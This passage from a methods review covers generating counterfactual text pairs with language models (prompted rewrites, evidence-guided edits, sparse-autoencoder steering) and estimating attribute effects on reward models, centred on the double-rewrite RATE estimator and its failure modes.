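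### Four ways to make a pair

The simplest way to generate a counterfactual pair is to give a model a base text and instruct it to change one attribute and leave the rest alone. Ben-Michael and Branson (2026), in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*, used this method to design a hypothetical experiment on whether profanity makes people see a comment as hate speech. They started with 21,630 comments from the social media sites Reddit and Gab, 42% of which contained profanity. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite wrote a clean version of each profane comment, under instructions to preserve its meaning, topic and style. The base text determines the subject and most of the content, but only the instruction keeps the model from changing other wording. About 6% of the rewrites still contained profanity.

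A researcher can also create a pair without a base text, by sending a model the same question twice, once with an added instruction such as "be concise" and once without. Only the question stays fixed, so the answers may also differ in their examples or recommendations, as two answers to an identical prompt often do.

More cautious researchers edit only particular passages. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the target attribute of some mathematics problems was an opinion stated in one sentence, so replacing or deleting that sentence changed nothing else. When an attribute is spread through a text, a model first has to find the passages that carry it. The rest of the text stays fixed only if the model then edits only those passages.

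The last method, steering, changes the model's internal state while it writes. The prompt stays the same, but any word of the output can change.

Off-target changes bias an estimate only if they add up. Suppose each unit of some other attribute $k$ adds $\beta_k$ to a reader's response, and the two versions of a text contain the amounts $B_k^{1}$ (with the target attribute) and $B_k^{0}$ (without it). If $\tau$ is the effect of the target attribute, the average difference between the versions is

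$$\tau + \sum_k \beta_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[B_k^{1} - B_k^{0}\big]$$

If a model makes some texts a little friendlier and others a little colder, the changes cancel out on average and only make the estimate less precise. But if each typo lowers an answer's rating by 2 points, and a model that adds the target attribute also fixes an average of 1.5 typos per text, the estimate is 3 points too high however many pairs the researcher collects. Ben-Michael and Branson use the size of this average shift to bound the bias that a set of rewrites could introduce, assuming that people's responses depend linearly on the other attributes.

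### Editing only where the attribute is

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) locates and edits passages to find out why a reward model scores one response above another. A language model first proposes a behaviour that might explain the gap, such as answering the question directly. A model then checks that this behaviour is clearly present in the higher-scoring response and weak or absent in the other, and copies out the short passages that show it. Guided by these passages, the rewriting model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The reward model then scores the rewrites.

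To test the editing, He and colleagues used 50 pairs of responses to compare this evidence-guided procedure with a direct instruction to add or remove the behaviour, and with random edits by a model that was not told which behaviour was being studied. GPT-5-mini wrote the rewrites, and two models rated them from 1 (a failed edit or a substantially altered response) to 10 (a minimal edit that changes the behaviour and preserves the rest).

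| | Adding: GPT-5-mini's rating | Adding: GPT-4.1-mini's rating | Removing: GPT-5-mini's rating | Removing: GPT-4.1-mini's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edit | 3.17 | 3.33 | 1.82 | 4.21 |
| Direct instruction | 9.38 | 9.44 | 7.97 | 8.43 |
| Evidence-guided edit | 9.60 | 9.49 | 9.32 | 9.19 |

The random edits had almost no chance of success, so the other two rows are the useful comparison. Guidance made little difference when the model had to add a behaviour but helped when it had to remove one. This makes sense, because guidance can point to where an existing behaviour appears in the text. But the guided procedure also discards behaviours that don't clearly distinguish the two responses, so part of its advantage may come from skipping difficult cases. GPT-5-mini also rated its own work.

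The examples that He and colleagues print are more revealing than the ratings. They give three, and each contains an off-target change:

- A user asks what "are used for entertainment", and the response is "FM system". The edit was supposed to mention the source of the information, and it produced "According to the statement, FM systems." It also corrected the singular to the plural. The reward rose from −1.82 to −0.62.
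- The edit was supposed to stop a response about flying cattle from answering the question first. It also reworded the explanation about wings and muscles. The reward fell from 7.06 to 5.75.
- A response about waves ended by asking, irrelevantly, whether there are water waves on the moon. The edit was supposed to ask the user which type of wave they meant, and it put this question in place of the irrelevant one. The reward rose by 2.47.

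For the waves example, He and colleagues also show the opposite edit, which removed a similar request from a better response by deleting only the last sentence. That lowered the reward by just 0.31. The two responses differ in many ways, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but removing the question about the moon probably accounts for some of the larger change.

### Turning up one feature inside the model

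While a language model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, its activations. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates the activations $a$ into a much longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then back again:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

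Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, not the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. Training rewards the network for reproducing $a$ accurately while keeping most entries in its hidden layer at zero. Researchers call these entries features, and many of them correspond to a recognisable topic or manner of speaking.

Feldman and colleagues steer a model by raising one feature by $\alpha\lVert a\rVert$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen strength and $\lVert a\rVert$ is the overall size of the activations. They translate the result back and restore whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce. Everything else then cancels, and the new activations are

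$$a' = a + \alpha\,\lVert a\rVert\, d$$

where $d$ is the column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ that belongs to the feature. Steering is therefore a push in one fixed direction at every token. In their simulations, the model commented on an existing text at 25 strengths between 0 and 1.2. This gives a series of comments on the same text, but since every word influences the ones after it, two comments in the series can end up saying quite different things.

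Feldman and colleagues score each feature in two ways. The intensity of a generated text is the average cosine similarity between its activations and $d$, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction. For each feature they then fit a straight line to the mean intensity at each strength and calculate

$$I^{*} = \frac{|\text{slope}| \times \text{range of intensity}}{\text{mean absolute distance from the line}}$$

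A feature scores highly on intensity, $I^{*}$, if the texts change strongly and in proportion to the push. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the coherence of every text from 0 to 3, and $J^{*}$ is the average rating. The combined score is $I^{*} \times J^{*}$. In Gemma-2-9B, features from a middle layer had an average combined score of 4.20 (intensity 1.71, coherence 2.41), compared with 1.16 (intensity 0.44, coherence 2.59) for features from an early layer. Coherence ranged only from 2.25 to 2.59 across all the models and layers, so the ranking depends almost entirely on intensity.

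Neither score measures off-target change. A rewrite can be fluent and strong in the target feature but also longer or more partisan than the original. Feldman and colleagues argue that a high score makes this less likely, since steering that fails to raise the target feature is more likely to raise correlated ones. But they write that steering is rarely "surgical", and they adjust statistically for the remaining differences.

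Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, directly measures the side effects of steering 300 features in each of four models. Stability is how consistently steering a feature changes the model's predictions across contexts. Collateral spread is how many other features move by more than a threshold, relative to the size of the intended effect. A small push of size $\alpha$ in direction $d$ changes another feature $j$ by roughly $\alpha\, g_j^{\top} d$, where $g_j$ is the direction to which feature $j$ is most sensitive. The push therefore changes many other features when $d$ overlaps with many of these directions.

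Duan used statistics computed beforehand, such as how crowded a feature's surroundings are, to partly predict which features would steer cleanly. Choosing features this way improved both stability and collateral spread in GPT-2-small, but only stability in Pythia-70M and only collateral spread in Llama-3.1-8B and, more weakly, Gemma-2-2B. This helps researchers who are free to choose among features, but one studying the effect of flattery has to steer flattery even if its surroundings are crowded.

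Sparsity itself seems to reduce unintended changes. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compares a sparse autoencoder with one that differs only in its training penalty. In all three models tested, the sparse version reached its targets about as well, with less change to what it was supposed to leave alone.

### Concise answers look less expert

The most systematic measurements of entanglement, the tendency of attributes to change together, come from pairs generated with two prompts. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 127 papers on conversational agents and identified the 12 style words used most often in their prompts. About half of the 342 agents in these papers had a prompt with only one style word, as if a developer could make an agent friendlier without changing its other attributes.

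Cho and colleagues took opening messages from two collections of conversations and had GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B answer each one, with and without a request such as "Please be concise in your response." Another copy of Qwen3-8B then judged which of the two answers showed each of the 12 styles more strongly. With 12 requests and 12 styles, this gives 144 win rates, and 50% means that the request had no effect on the style. Some of them are:

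| The model had to be | Judged on | Win rate against the plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | Expert | 25.6% |
| Concise | Helpful | 23.2% |
| Expert | Concise | 42.5% |
| Expert | Efficient | 66.0% |
| Empathetic | Impartial | 57.6% |
| Impartial | Empathetic | 40.1% |

An answer written to be concise looked less expert than the plain answer about three times out of four. Asking for empathy made answers look more impartial, but asking for impartiality made them look less empathetic. A single correlation between the two attributes would hide this asymmetry, so a researcher has to measure the side effects of each requested change separately.

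No person read these answers, and the result could come partly from the judge, Qwen3-8B, a small model that may rate answers as more expert because they are longer. People may do something similar, since participants in the PRISM data also tended to find longer answers more informative. If readers infer expertise from length alone, then looking less expert is a consequence of being concise, and no rewrite should remove it. But if the concise answers also left out facts they had room for, a better rewrite could have kept them. The win rates don't distinguish between these explanations. In task-oriented conversations, the effects were also strong for Qwen3-8B but weak for GPT-5-mini.

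Cho and colleagues then tried to restore the lost expertise by asking Llama-3-8B to be both concise and expert.

| Request | Win rate on concise | Win rate on expert |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 81.2% | 28.1% |
| Expert | 47.9% | 70.9% |
| Concise and expert | 48.2% | 70.9% |
| Concise, with steering towards expert | 36.7% | 66.0% |

The combined request gave almost the same result as asking for expertise alone. Steering did worse on both measures. Cho and colleagues suggest that expertise requires a minimum length, which would make the conflict unavoidable. Other combinations worked better. When they asked Qwen3-8B to be polite and efficient, its win rate rose from 69.7% to 98.3% on politeness and from 44.0% to 64.1% on efficiency.

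### What a shorter answer leaves out

Rewriting often changes a text's length even when length is not the target, and the text can become longer or shorter. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), two models altered six posts under four prompts, and the results had more words, punctuation and line breaks than the originals. The shortest post, at two sentences, changed the most. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), rewriting shortened news articles from an average of 230.8 words to 138.8 and kept only about half of the names.

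Controlling the length, an obvious remedy, can go wrong, as Han (2026) shows in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*. A model that Han trained on short, plainly written Korean answers became slightly more likely to answer ambiguous social questions when the correct response was that nobody could know, while models trained on the original long answers became less likely to. To test whether length was responsible, Han made control answers by cutting each original at the end of a sentence, at about the length of its short counterpart. The median length was 1,076 characters for the originals and 143 for the short answers.

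| Share of answers with | Original | Cut to length |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 51.5% | 23.5% |
| Clarifying questions | 33.7% | 8.7% |
| Requests for more information | 25.4% | 7.1% |
| Formatted lists | 58.0% | 15.2% |

Answers tend to commit to something at the start and leave qualifications and questions for later, so cutting them short also removed most of the caution. The models trained on the shortened answers fell between the other two groups, which could be due to length, caution or both.

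Han then had a model write answers that were short but still cautious. Their median length was 153 characters, 59.9% contained hedges, and 32.2% contained a question. But a short answer that includes a question usually has to end with it, and 15.2% of these answers ended with a question, compared with 4.6% of the originals. Three training runs on these answers changed the rate of answering by −0.6, +1.7 and −2.5 percentage points, which is too inconsistent to support a conclusion.

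Han's texts were training examples that nobody rated, but a study of how length affects preferences would have the same problem. If truncation removes clarifying questions that readers like, comparing full answers with truncated ones would overstate the appeal of length.

### Which changes could a better rewriter avoid?

A rewriting model would make some off-target changes for many different targets. Fixing typos is the standard example, and the plural in "FM systems" is a small case of it. A model can also overuse particular words. When Gemini removed profanity in Ben-Michael and Branson's study, it often replaced insults with "foolish", which occurs in only 0.05% of the real comments.

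A rewriter's habits can in principle be removed, because changing the target attribute doesn't require them. A different rewriter might not have them, and researchers can forbid the ones they notice. The rules in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation*, for example, require the editor to leave even awkward phrasing alone. Researchers can also rewrite both versions so that the same habits appear in each. But telling a model to stop may not be enough. Han's Korean answers often contained text in other scripts, and an instruction not to write in Chinese did not change how often this happened. Suppressing the unwanted scripts during generation reduced the rate from 17.1% to zero, but there is no comparable way to suppress a tone.

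Other changes come from correlations that the model learned from text. Experts often use jargon, so a model asked for an expert tone also adds jargon. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) cites earlier work in which counterfactual versions of texts also changed the protagonists' professions, because of biases in the model and its training data. These changes are also avoidable in principle, since experts can write plainly, but they are harder to prevent because the model has to write something less typical than the text it learned from.

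An experiment by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, suggests that instructions might better prevent unintended changes if they give definite values for the attributes that should stay fixed. When models simulated people with a given attitude to risk, changing that attitude also changed the colour of phone case the person chose. Telling the models that the person had no colour preference still left the choice changing in 38% to 76% of test cases, depending on the model. Stating a definite preference reduced this to 4% or less.

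If the result from choosing phone cases carries over to rewriting, which is a different task, "use exactly as many technical terms as the original" should work better than "change nothing else". The researcher would then have to name every attribute worth protecting, which counterfactual pairs were supposed to make unnecessary. A specific instruction can also interfere with the target. In one of the models, stating a preference for muted colours reduced the effect of the risk attitude on decisions about risk by 18%.

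Finally, some changes follow from what the attribute means, so no rewriter can avoid them. A refusal doesn't help the user, and an answer cut from 1,000 characters to 150 has to leave out or compress something.

It can be hard to tell which changes are required and which the model just tends to make. Losing hedges looked like a necessary part of shortening Han's answers until someone wrote short answers that kept them. The position of the question, though, may be nearly unavoidable at that length. A single text with the target attribute but not the supposed side effect shows that the side effect isn't required. A model's failure to produce such a text is much weaker evidence that the side effect is required, because a person or a stronger model might succeed.

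### Checking the pair

A manipulation check tests whether readers perceive the intended change and no other. Typically, a separate group of people rates both versions on the target attribute and several others, and the ratings should differ only on the target. Cho and colleagues' win rates work like such a check, with a model in place of the readers. By this measure, the request for conciseness changes conciseness as intended, but it also changes expertise and helpfulness.

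Researchers often check only whether the target changed. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes edits meant to reverse a reviewer's opinion of one aspect of a product. One of them turned "easy to use" into "bad laptop". A reader would agree that the review had become more negative, but it no longer mentioned ease of use. Other failed edits changed facts such as the price, or left both praise and criticism of the same aspect in the text.

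Whether rewrites pass a check also depends on the treatment being studied. The study of LinkedIn posts concluded that "the alteration worked as intended", because length and formatting had changed while the content had mostly stayed the same. That conclusion is reasonable if the treatment is alteration by AI, but in a study of tone, the same changes in length and formatting would be a reason to reject the texts.

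A more basic limit of reader ratings is that they cover only the attributes readers are asked about. They also mix what is in the text with what readers infer from it. A reader who has just been complimented may rate the answer as more accurate, even if both versions contain the same facts. The pair would then seem to fail the check for unintended changes because the flattery raised the accuracy rating. Counting facts, words and hedges in both versions helps show whether the rewrite changed the content or only the reader's impression of it.

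A successful check doesn't show that the researcher manipulated the intended cause. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns against manipulations that reproduce only the language associated with a cause. A study of flattery would have this problem if it only added "Great question".

Small checks also provide less evidence than they seem to. In the entertainment news study, someone read ten rewritten articles and found that nine kept the key facts. One failure in ten is compatible with a true failure rate from below 1% to about 45%.

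Because human checks are slow, many researchers use a model to check rewrites. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation*, the editor could declare an edit infeasible. Claude Sonnet judged each rewrite using only the input, the rewrite and the target. Claude Opus corrected the failures once, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that failed again. This filtering catches many bad edits, but it also changes which base texts remain. If hostile comments are the hardest to rewrite, the estimate will mostly reflect mild ones.

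A model's yes-or-no verdict on one attribute can also be a poor guide to a related one. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had a Gemini model score 8,830 responses for sycophancy, untruthfulness and refusal. A yes-or-no verdict based on the refusal score explained only 29% of the variation in the sycophancy scores, partly because many of the prompts asked for nothing harmful, so there was nothing to refuse. The sycophancy and untruthfulness scores correlated at 0.40. Many of the prompts contained false claims, and agreeing with a false claim is both sycophantic and untrue. The Gemini model may also have marked flattering answers down on both scales. Keough's human ratings can't settle whether it did, because the five raters were Keough, three relatives and one other person from the same circle.

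Asking a model whether an irrelevant attribute affects its decisions is no more reliable. In Ren and colleagues' simulated investment decisions, the models correctly answered that the person they were simulating had no colour preference. But adding colour labels to the funds' brochures still changed the estimated effect of the person's risk attitude by 25.5 percentage points.

Researchers can also check for unintended changes without a list of attributes. Ben-Michael and Branson trained a classifier to tell profane comments from clean ones using a numerical summary of each text. It still separated the two groups fairly well after Gemini's rewriting, which they take as a sign that the model had changed more than the profanity. The separation alone is weak evidence, because the summary also reflects the profanity. But by reading the comments that were easiest to classify, they discovered the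 overuse of "foolish", which few researchers would have thought to include in a questionnaire.

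## Does rewriting twice remove the error?

A rewriting model may have many habits, like the overuse of "foolish", that researchers never notice. Reber and colleagues proposed the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, to cancel such habits without finding them. A model rewrites each text to change the target attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. The researcher compares the two rewrites and ignores the original, so any habit present in both cancels out.

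### Three estimators

Suppose a dataset contains $n_1$ responses with the target attribute ($w_i=1$) and $n_0$ without it ($w_i=0$). The naive estimator is the difference between the two groups' average rewards, $\bar R_1 - \bar R_0$. This is the comparison that made length look valuable in the invented example about accurate answers.

The other two estimators need rewrites. Let $\text{Re}(y,w)$ be the text that a model produces when instructed to give $y$ the attribute ($w=1$) or remove it ($w=0$). The single-rewrite estimator compares each original with its rewrite:

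$$\hat\tau_i^{\text{single}} = \begin{cases} R(x_i,y_i) - R\big(x_i,\text{Re}(y_i,0)\big) & \text{if } w_i=1\\[2pt] R\big(x_i,\text{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - R(x_i,y_i) & \text{if } w_i=0 \end{cases}$$

The double-rewrite estimator, which is RATE, replaces the original with the rewrite of the rewrite:

$$\hat\tau_i^{\text{double}} = \begin{cases} R\big(x_i,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - R\big(x_i,\text{Re}(y_i,0)\big) & \text{if } w_i=1\\[2pt] R\big(x_i,\text{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - R\big(x_i,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big) & \text{if } w_i=0 \end{cases}$$

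The full procedure is short:

1. Label each response as having the attribute or not, with a classifier if the dataset has no labels.
2. Rewrite each response to the opposite value, then rewrite the result back.
3. Score both rewrites and subtract, always taking the version with the attribute minus the version without it.
4. Average the differences over the responses that originally had the attribute to get the ATT, and over the others to get the ATU.
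5. Weight these two averages by $n_1$ and $n_0$ to get the ATE.

The original's own score is never used. With GPT-4o as the rewriter, both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

An example from Reber and colleagues shows why they rewrite the text twice. The original has the target attribute and many typos, and GPT-4o corrects the typos while removing the attribute.

| Version | Target attribute | Typos | Reward |
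|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Present | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | Absent | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Present | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, so the reward model appears to penalise the attribute. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, so the whole penalty was for the typos.

### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues divide a response's attributes into three groups: the target $W$; the attributes $Z$ that rewriting leaves alone, such as topic or language; and the attributes $\xi$ that rewriting may change, such as punctuation and word choice. They then make two assumptions.

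One is that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Each time the model rewrites a text, it draws a new $\xi$ from the same distribution, whether it is adding the attribute or removing it. The other is that the side effects add to the reward without interacting with anything else:

$$R(X,W,Z,\xi) = R_{W,Z}(X,W,Z) + R_{\xi}(X,\xi)$$

The theorem still holds if the target interacts with $Z$. For example, jargon could please readers of medical answers and annoy readers of recipes.

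Take a response that has the attribute. Its first rewrite lacks the attribute and has side effects $\xi'$, and its second rewrite has the attribute again, with side effects $\xi''$. The difference in reward is

$$\underbrace{R_{W,Z}(X,1,Z) - R_{W,Z}(X,0,Z)}_{\text{effect of the attribute}} + \underbrace{R_\xi(X,\xi'') - R_\xi(X,\xi')}_{\text{zero on average}}$$

Since $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ come from the same distribution, their contributions have the same mean and cancel when averaged over many responses. Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is therefore unbiased for the ATT, the ATU and the ATE, and that its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A single rewrite leaves $R_\xi(X,\xi) - R_\xi(X,\xi')$, where $\xi$ belongs to the original, and this difference need not average to zero.

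A single rewrite is sometimes enough to estimate the ATE. Suppose rewriting raises any response's reward by $m$ through better formatting. The estimated effect is too low by $m$ for responses that had the attribute, because the rewrite without it is better formatted, and too high by $m$ for the others. If half the dataset has the attribute, these errors cancel in the ATE, although the ATT and ATU are both wrong. A second rewrite changes the ATE more when one group is larger or has more for the rewriter to correct, as in the typo example.

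### Tests where the answer is known

Nobody knows how much a real reward model should respond to length, so Reber and colleagues also ran semi-synthetic tests, in which they altered or resampled real texts to create a misleading correlation. In one test, they measured whether a film review's reward depends on whether it begins with a vowel, which should hardly matter. Many of the reviews that begin with a vowel contain scrambled words such as "aer" and "yoru".

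The randomly sampled examples include three of these reviews, scored by a reward model called ArmoRM. The estimated average effect of the vowel is −0.021 with single rewrites and 0.0001 with double rewrites, which shows the effect of the typos cancelling out. But two of the three first rewrites still begin with a vowel ("Up until" became "Until"), so on those texts the estimate would have been near zero even if vowels mattered.

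Another review suggests that the side effects can cancel even when the stated assumptions fail. GPT-4o corrected the review's first sentence but left the rest scrambled, including a reference to "The Sevne Samruai". The second rewrite left the same words scrambled, so it did not draw a fresh set of side effects, but the estimate still moved from −0.010 to 0.0002. Cancellation only requires the two rewrites to have the same side effects on average.

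A further test replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to recognise positive sentiment. Length should have almost no effect on its scores, because it classifies reviews accurately. The test used 9,148 film reviews. Half were long and half were positive at every setting, but the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%. The naive estimate of length's effect grew as length and sentiment became more correlated, while RATE's stayed near zero. At 100%, every long review was positive and every short one negative, so the dataset had no overlap. Rewriting supplied the missing long negative and short positive reviews.

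The third test measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, using 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, complexity and other qualities. The naive estimate rose as helpful responses became more likely to be complex. The single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates both stayed nearly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate varied somewhat less. This is weaker evidence, because the true effect is unknown and an estimator with a constant bias would also be steady. Half the responses were also helpful at every setting, and single rewriting is most likely to get the ATE right at that proportion.

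### How much reward models care about length

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to three leading reward models of the time. The naive estimator overstated how much one of them, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, rewarded length. NCSOFT, a Korean company, had built the second to correct biases in FsfairX, including its length bias. By RATE's estimate, NCSOFT's model no longer had the length bias but had begun to penalise complexity. The third model, ArmoRM, had little length bias and did not penalise complexity.

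Single and double rewrites also gave considerably different results for length, especially on ELI5, a dataset of Reddit questions and answers. The paper prints eight randomly sampled answers with their ArmoRM scores, which average as follows.

| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect of length, single | Effect of length, double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 0.109 | 0.138 (long) | 0.134 (short) | +0.029 | +0.004 |
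| Four long answers | 0.123 | 0.114 (short) | 0.114 (long) | +0.009 | 0.000 |

Eight answers are far too few to measure an effect, but they show how an effect can shrink. The short answers scored higher after they were lengthened, and kept most of that gain when they were shortened again. GPT-4o had also turned casual Reddit posts into tidy prose, and ArmoRM seems to have rewarded that.

The long answers need a different explanation, because their scores fell when GPT-4o shortened them and did not recover when it lengthened them again. Perhaps shortening removed details that had raised their ArmoRM scores, and GPT-4o could only replace those details with padding. In that case, RATE estimates the effect of padding. Someone who wants to know whether an assistant could raise its reward by being wordy needs this estimate, but it doesn't show that the longer answers people write have no advantage.

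### When the first rewrite can't be undone

Lost details are a serious problem when they make up the target attribute. In one HelpSteer example, a user asks for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original response names five, with artists and chart positions. GPT-4o made it less helpful by reducing it to "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When instructed to make this helpful again, it wrote a friendlier sentence that still named no songs. The procedure doesn't show the rewriter the user's question, so GPT-4o could hardly have done better.

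The three scores were 0.102, 0.059 and 0.068. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.043 (0.102 − 0.059). The double-rewrite estimate, which measures the effect of a friendlier sentence, is 0.009 (0.068 − 0.059).

The example is fairly typical. Of the eight HelpSteer responses that the paper samples at random for helpfulness, seven were helpful before rewriting. Those seven scored 0.140 on average before rewriting, 0.103 after the first rewrite and 0.102 after the second, so the estimated effect is 0.038 with a single rewrite and roughly zero with a double rewrite. ArmoRM probably does reward helpfulness, and the effect probably disappears because GPT-4o removed the helpfulness and couldn't restore it. The theorem assumes that the second rewrite restores the attribute.

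Rewriting a text back can also overshoot the original. In another dataset, a description of bouillabaisse as a great example of a seafood soup was labeled negative in sentiment. It scored 0.100. GPT-4o made it a "wonderful" example (0.102) and then, when rewriting it back to negative, a "disappointing" one (0.051). Because the original was mildly approving, the single rewrite compares enthusiasm with mild approval, a difference of 0.002, while the double rewrite compares enthusiasm with disapproval, a difference of 0.052. Reber and colleagues noticed such cases and advise using only datasets in which every text clearly has or lacks the attribute.

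Rewriting may alter even attributes that seem unlikely to change. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that models significantly changed the meaning of essays when told to correct only the grammar, so some of what the theorem places in $Z$ may belong in $\xi$.

### When adding and removing have opposite side effects

Let $m_1$ be the average contribution of the side effects when the model adds the attribute, and $m_0$ the same when it removes the attribute. If the side effects are additive, RATE's estimate tends towards

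$$\text{ATE} + (m_1 - m_0)$$

Typos cancel because the model corrects them either way, which makes $m_1$ and $m_0$ equal. Now suppose that adding jargon to a text lengthens it by 40 words and removing jargon shortens it by 40. Suppose also that jargon itself lowers an answer's rating by 3 points, while every 10 extra words raise it by 1 point.

| Version | Jargon | Words | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
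| Original | No | 150 | 60 |
| First rewrite | Yes | 190 | 61 |
| Second rewrite | No | 150 | 60 |

Both estimators give +1, but the effect of jargon at a fixed length is −3, so even the sign is wrong. More rewriting would not help, because a third rewrite would add the 40 words back.

Comparing the scores of the original and the second rewrite would not reveal the problem either. Both texts have the same value of the target attribute, so any difference between their scores must come from rewriting. Nikolaos Ignatiadis first suggested rewriting twice to Reber and colleagues as a test of this kind. But in the jargon example, the second rewrite could match the original word for word, and the test would show no error even though the estimate was off by 4 points.

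Such side effects occur in RATE's own data. In the one full example of a rewrite for complexity, the complex version has 88 words and the simpler version made from it has 77. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar effect in another model, which made a text more informal by adding filler phrases. These lengthened its sentences and raised its measured reading difficulty. In the study by Cho and colleagues, requests for conciseness and expertise also had side effects, which varied with the instruction. Whether the extra words count as an error depends on the comparison the researcher wants, as with the length of a compliment. If they are part of the treatment, +1 is the right answer.

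Side effects can also depend on the order of the rewrites, since the first starts from the original, often written by a person, and the second starts from a model's output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had several models paraphrase texts 15 times in a row. The earlier version was hard to predict from the later one at first but soon became easy to predict, and the texts settled into alternating between two similar forms. The first rewrite therefore seems to change a text in ways that later ones don't.

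This does no harm if the second rewrite only keeps those changes. If it adds more polish, RATE's estimate will be too high for texts that started with the attribute and too low for the others. Error could also arise because one of RATE's rewrites has the attribute and the other lacks it. If the model switches between two phrasings at each step, the phrasing will change together with the attribute. These differences might average out across texts, but that would need to be checked.

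*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question of order by making two independent rewrites of each original, one in each direction. Language models rewrote and reviewed 120 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Making the technical language more formal raised the overall score by an average of 0.142 points, but making it plainer also raised the score, by 0.034. A researcher who had only the plainer rewrites would conclude that AI reviewers like plain language. Subtracting one gain from the other removes any effect the two rewrites share and leaves a difference of 0.108 points in favour of formality.

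This works only for texts that can be rewritten in both directions, and it would not remove the 40 words either. *Compared to What?* (2026) proposes a more modest control, testing whether changing an attribute has a larger effect than a harmless edit of the same text. This can show that an apparent effect is only a response to editing, but a large effect could still come from jargon, length or both.

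### An estimate for rewritten texts

Side effects that are the same in both directions can still mislead if they interact with the target. Suppose all the base texts contain typos, the model always corrects them, and readers find typos worse in a text that sounds technical. Average ratings out of 10 might be as follows.

| | With typos | Without typos |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 6 |
| Technical | 7 | 10 |

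Technical language raises the score by 2 points in the texts as people wrote them. RATE estimates 4 because both versions it compares are free of typos. Rewriting a plain text only once gives a worse estimate of 5, the difference between scores of 10 and 5. RATE's estimate is correct for the texts after GPT-4o has cleaned them up.

In general, RATE compares two texts that both have the rewriting model's wording, formatting and tone. The estimate applies to the original texts only if none of these alters the effect of the target attribute. This may be a minor limitation for a developer, since a reward model mostly scores machine-written responses anyway. It matters more for a study of letters, reviews or Reddit posts, where a compliment in a person's own clumsy words may come across quite differently from the same compliment reworded by GPT-4o.

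### From reward models to people

All the tests above used models that score texts, so they do not show that RATE works with human readers. A reward model gives each text one score, returns the same score every time and isn't influenced by having seen the other version, but any of this may not be true of people. With human readers, researchers would have to assign each reader one version at random, or treat both versions shown together as a single stimulus, as Fong and Grimmer's first assumption requires.

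Side effects that cancel in rewards may not cancel when people choose between two texts. Reber and colleagues extend RATE to judges that compare responses by replacing the difference between two rewards with the judge's preference between the two rewrites. The proof carries over directly when that preference is a difference between two rewards, but a win rate isn't one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a version with an attribute worth one unit of reward wins about 73% of comparisons with an otherwise identical version. Suppose side effects add two units to the version with the attribute in half of the pairs and to the version without it in the other half. They cancel in the average reward, but the version with the attribute now wins 95% of the comparisons in one half and 27% in the other, which is 61% overall. Side effects that cancel for a reward model would therefore make human preferences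 look weaker than they are. Fitting a model of choice that allows pairs to vary would help, as would collecting numerical ratings, provided that readers use the scale evenly.

The manipulation check also has to compare the first rewrite with the second, because those are the texts readers compare in a RATE study. Checking the original against the first rewrite can miss a failure like the song list. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which gave RATE pairs to human judges, illustrates added jargon with a sentence that grows from 9 words to 15. Measuring length, facts and hedges separately for texts that gained the attribute and texts that lost it would show whether the side effects differ by direction. The side effects needn't be exactly equal in both directions. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for calibrating AI judges with rewritten texts, requires only that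 unintended changes have small effects compared with the intended one. This standard is hard to meet for a subtle attribute, because even a minor change in length may matter more to human readers than the attribute does.

It would also help to have some readers rate the original. If they rate it differently from the second rewrite, which is meant to have the same value of the target attribute, then rewriting itself affects ratings. That would be a reason to test whether the attribute has the same effect in texts that no model has edited, for example by having people edit a sample of the originals by hand.

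## Can statistical adjustment or human editing repair imperfect pairs?

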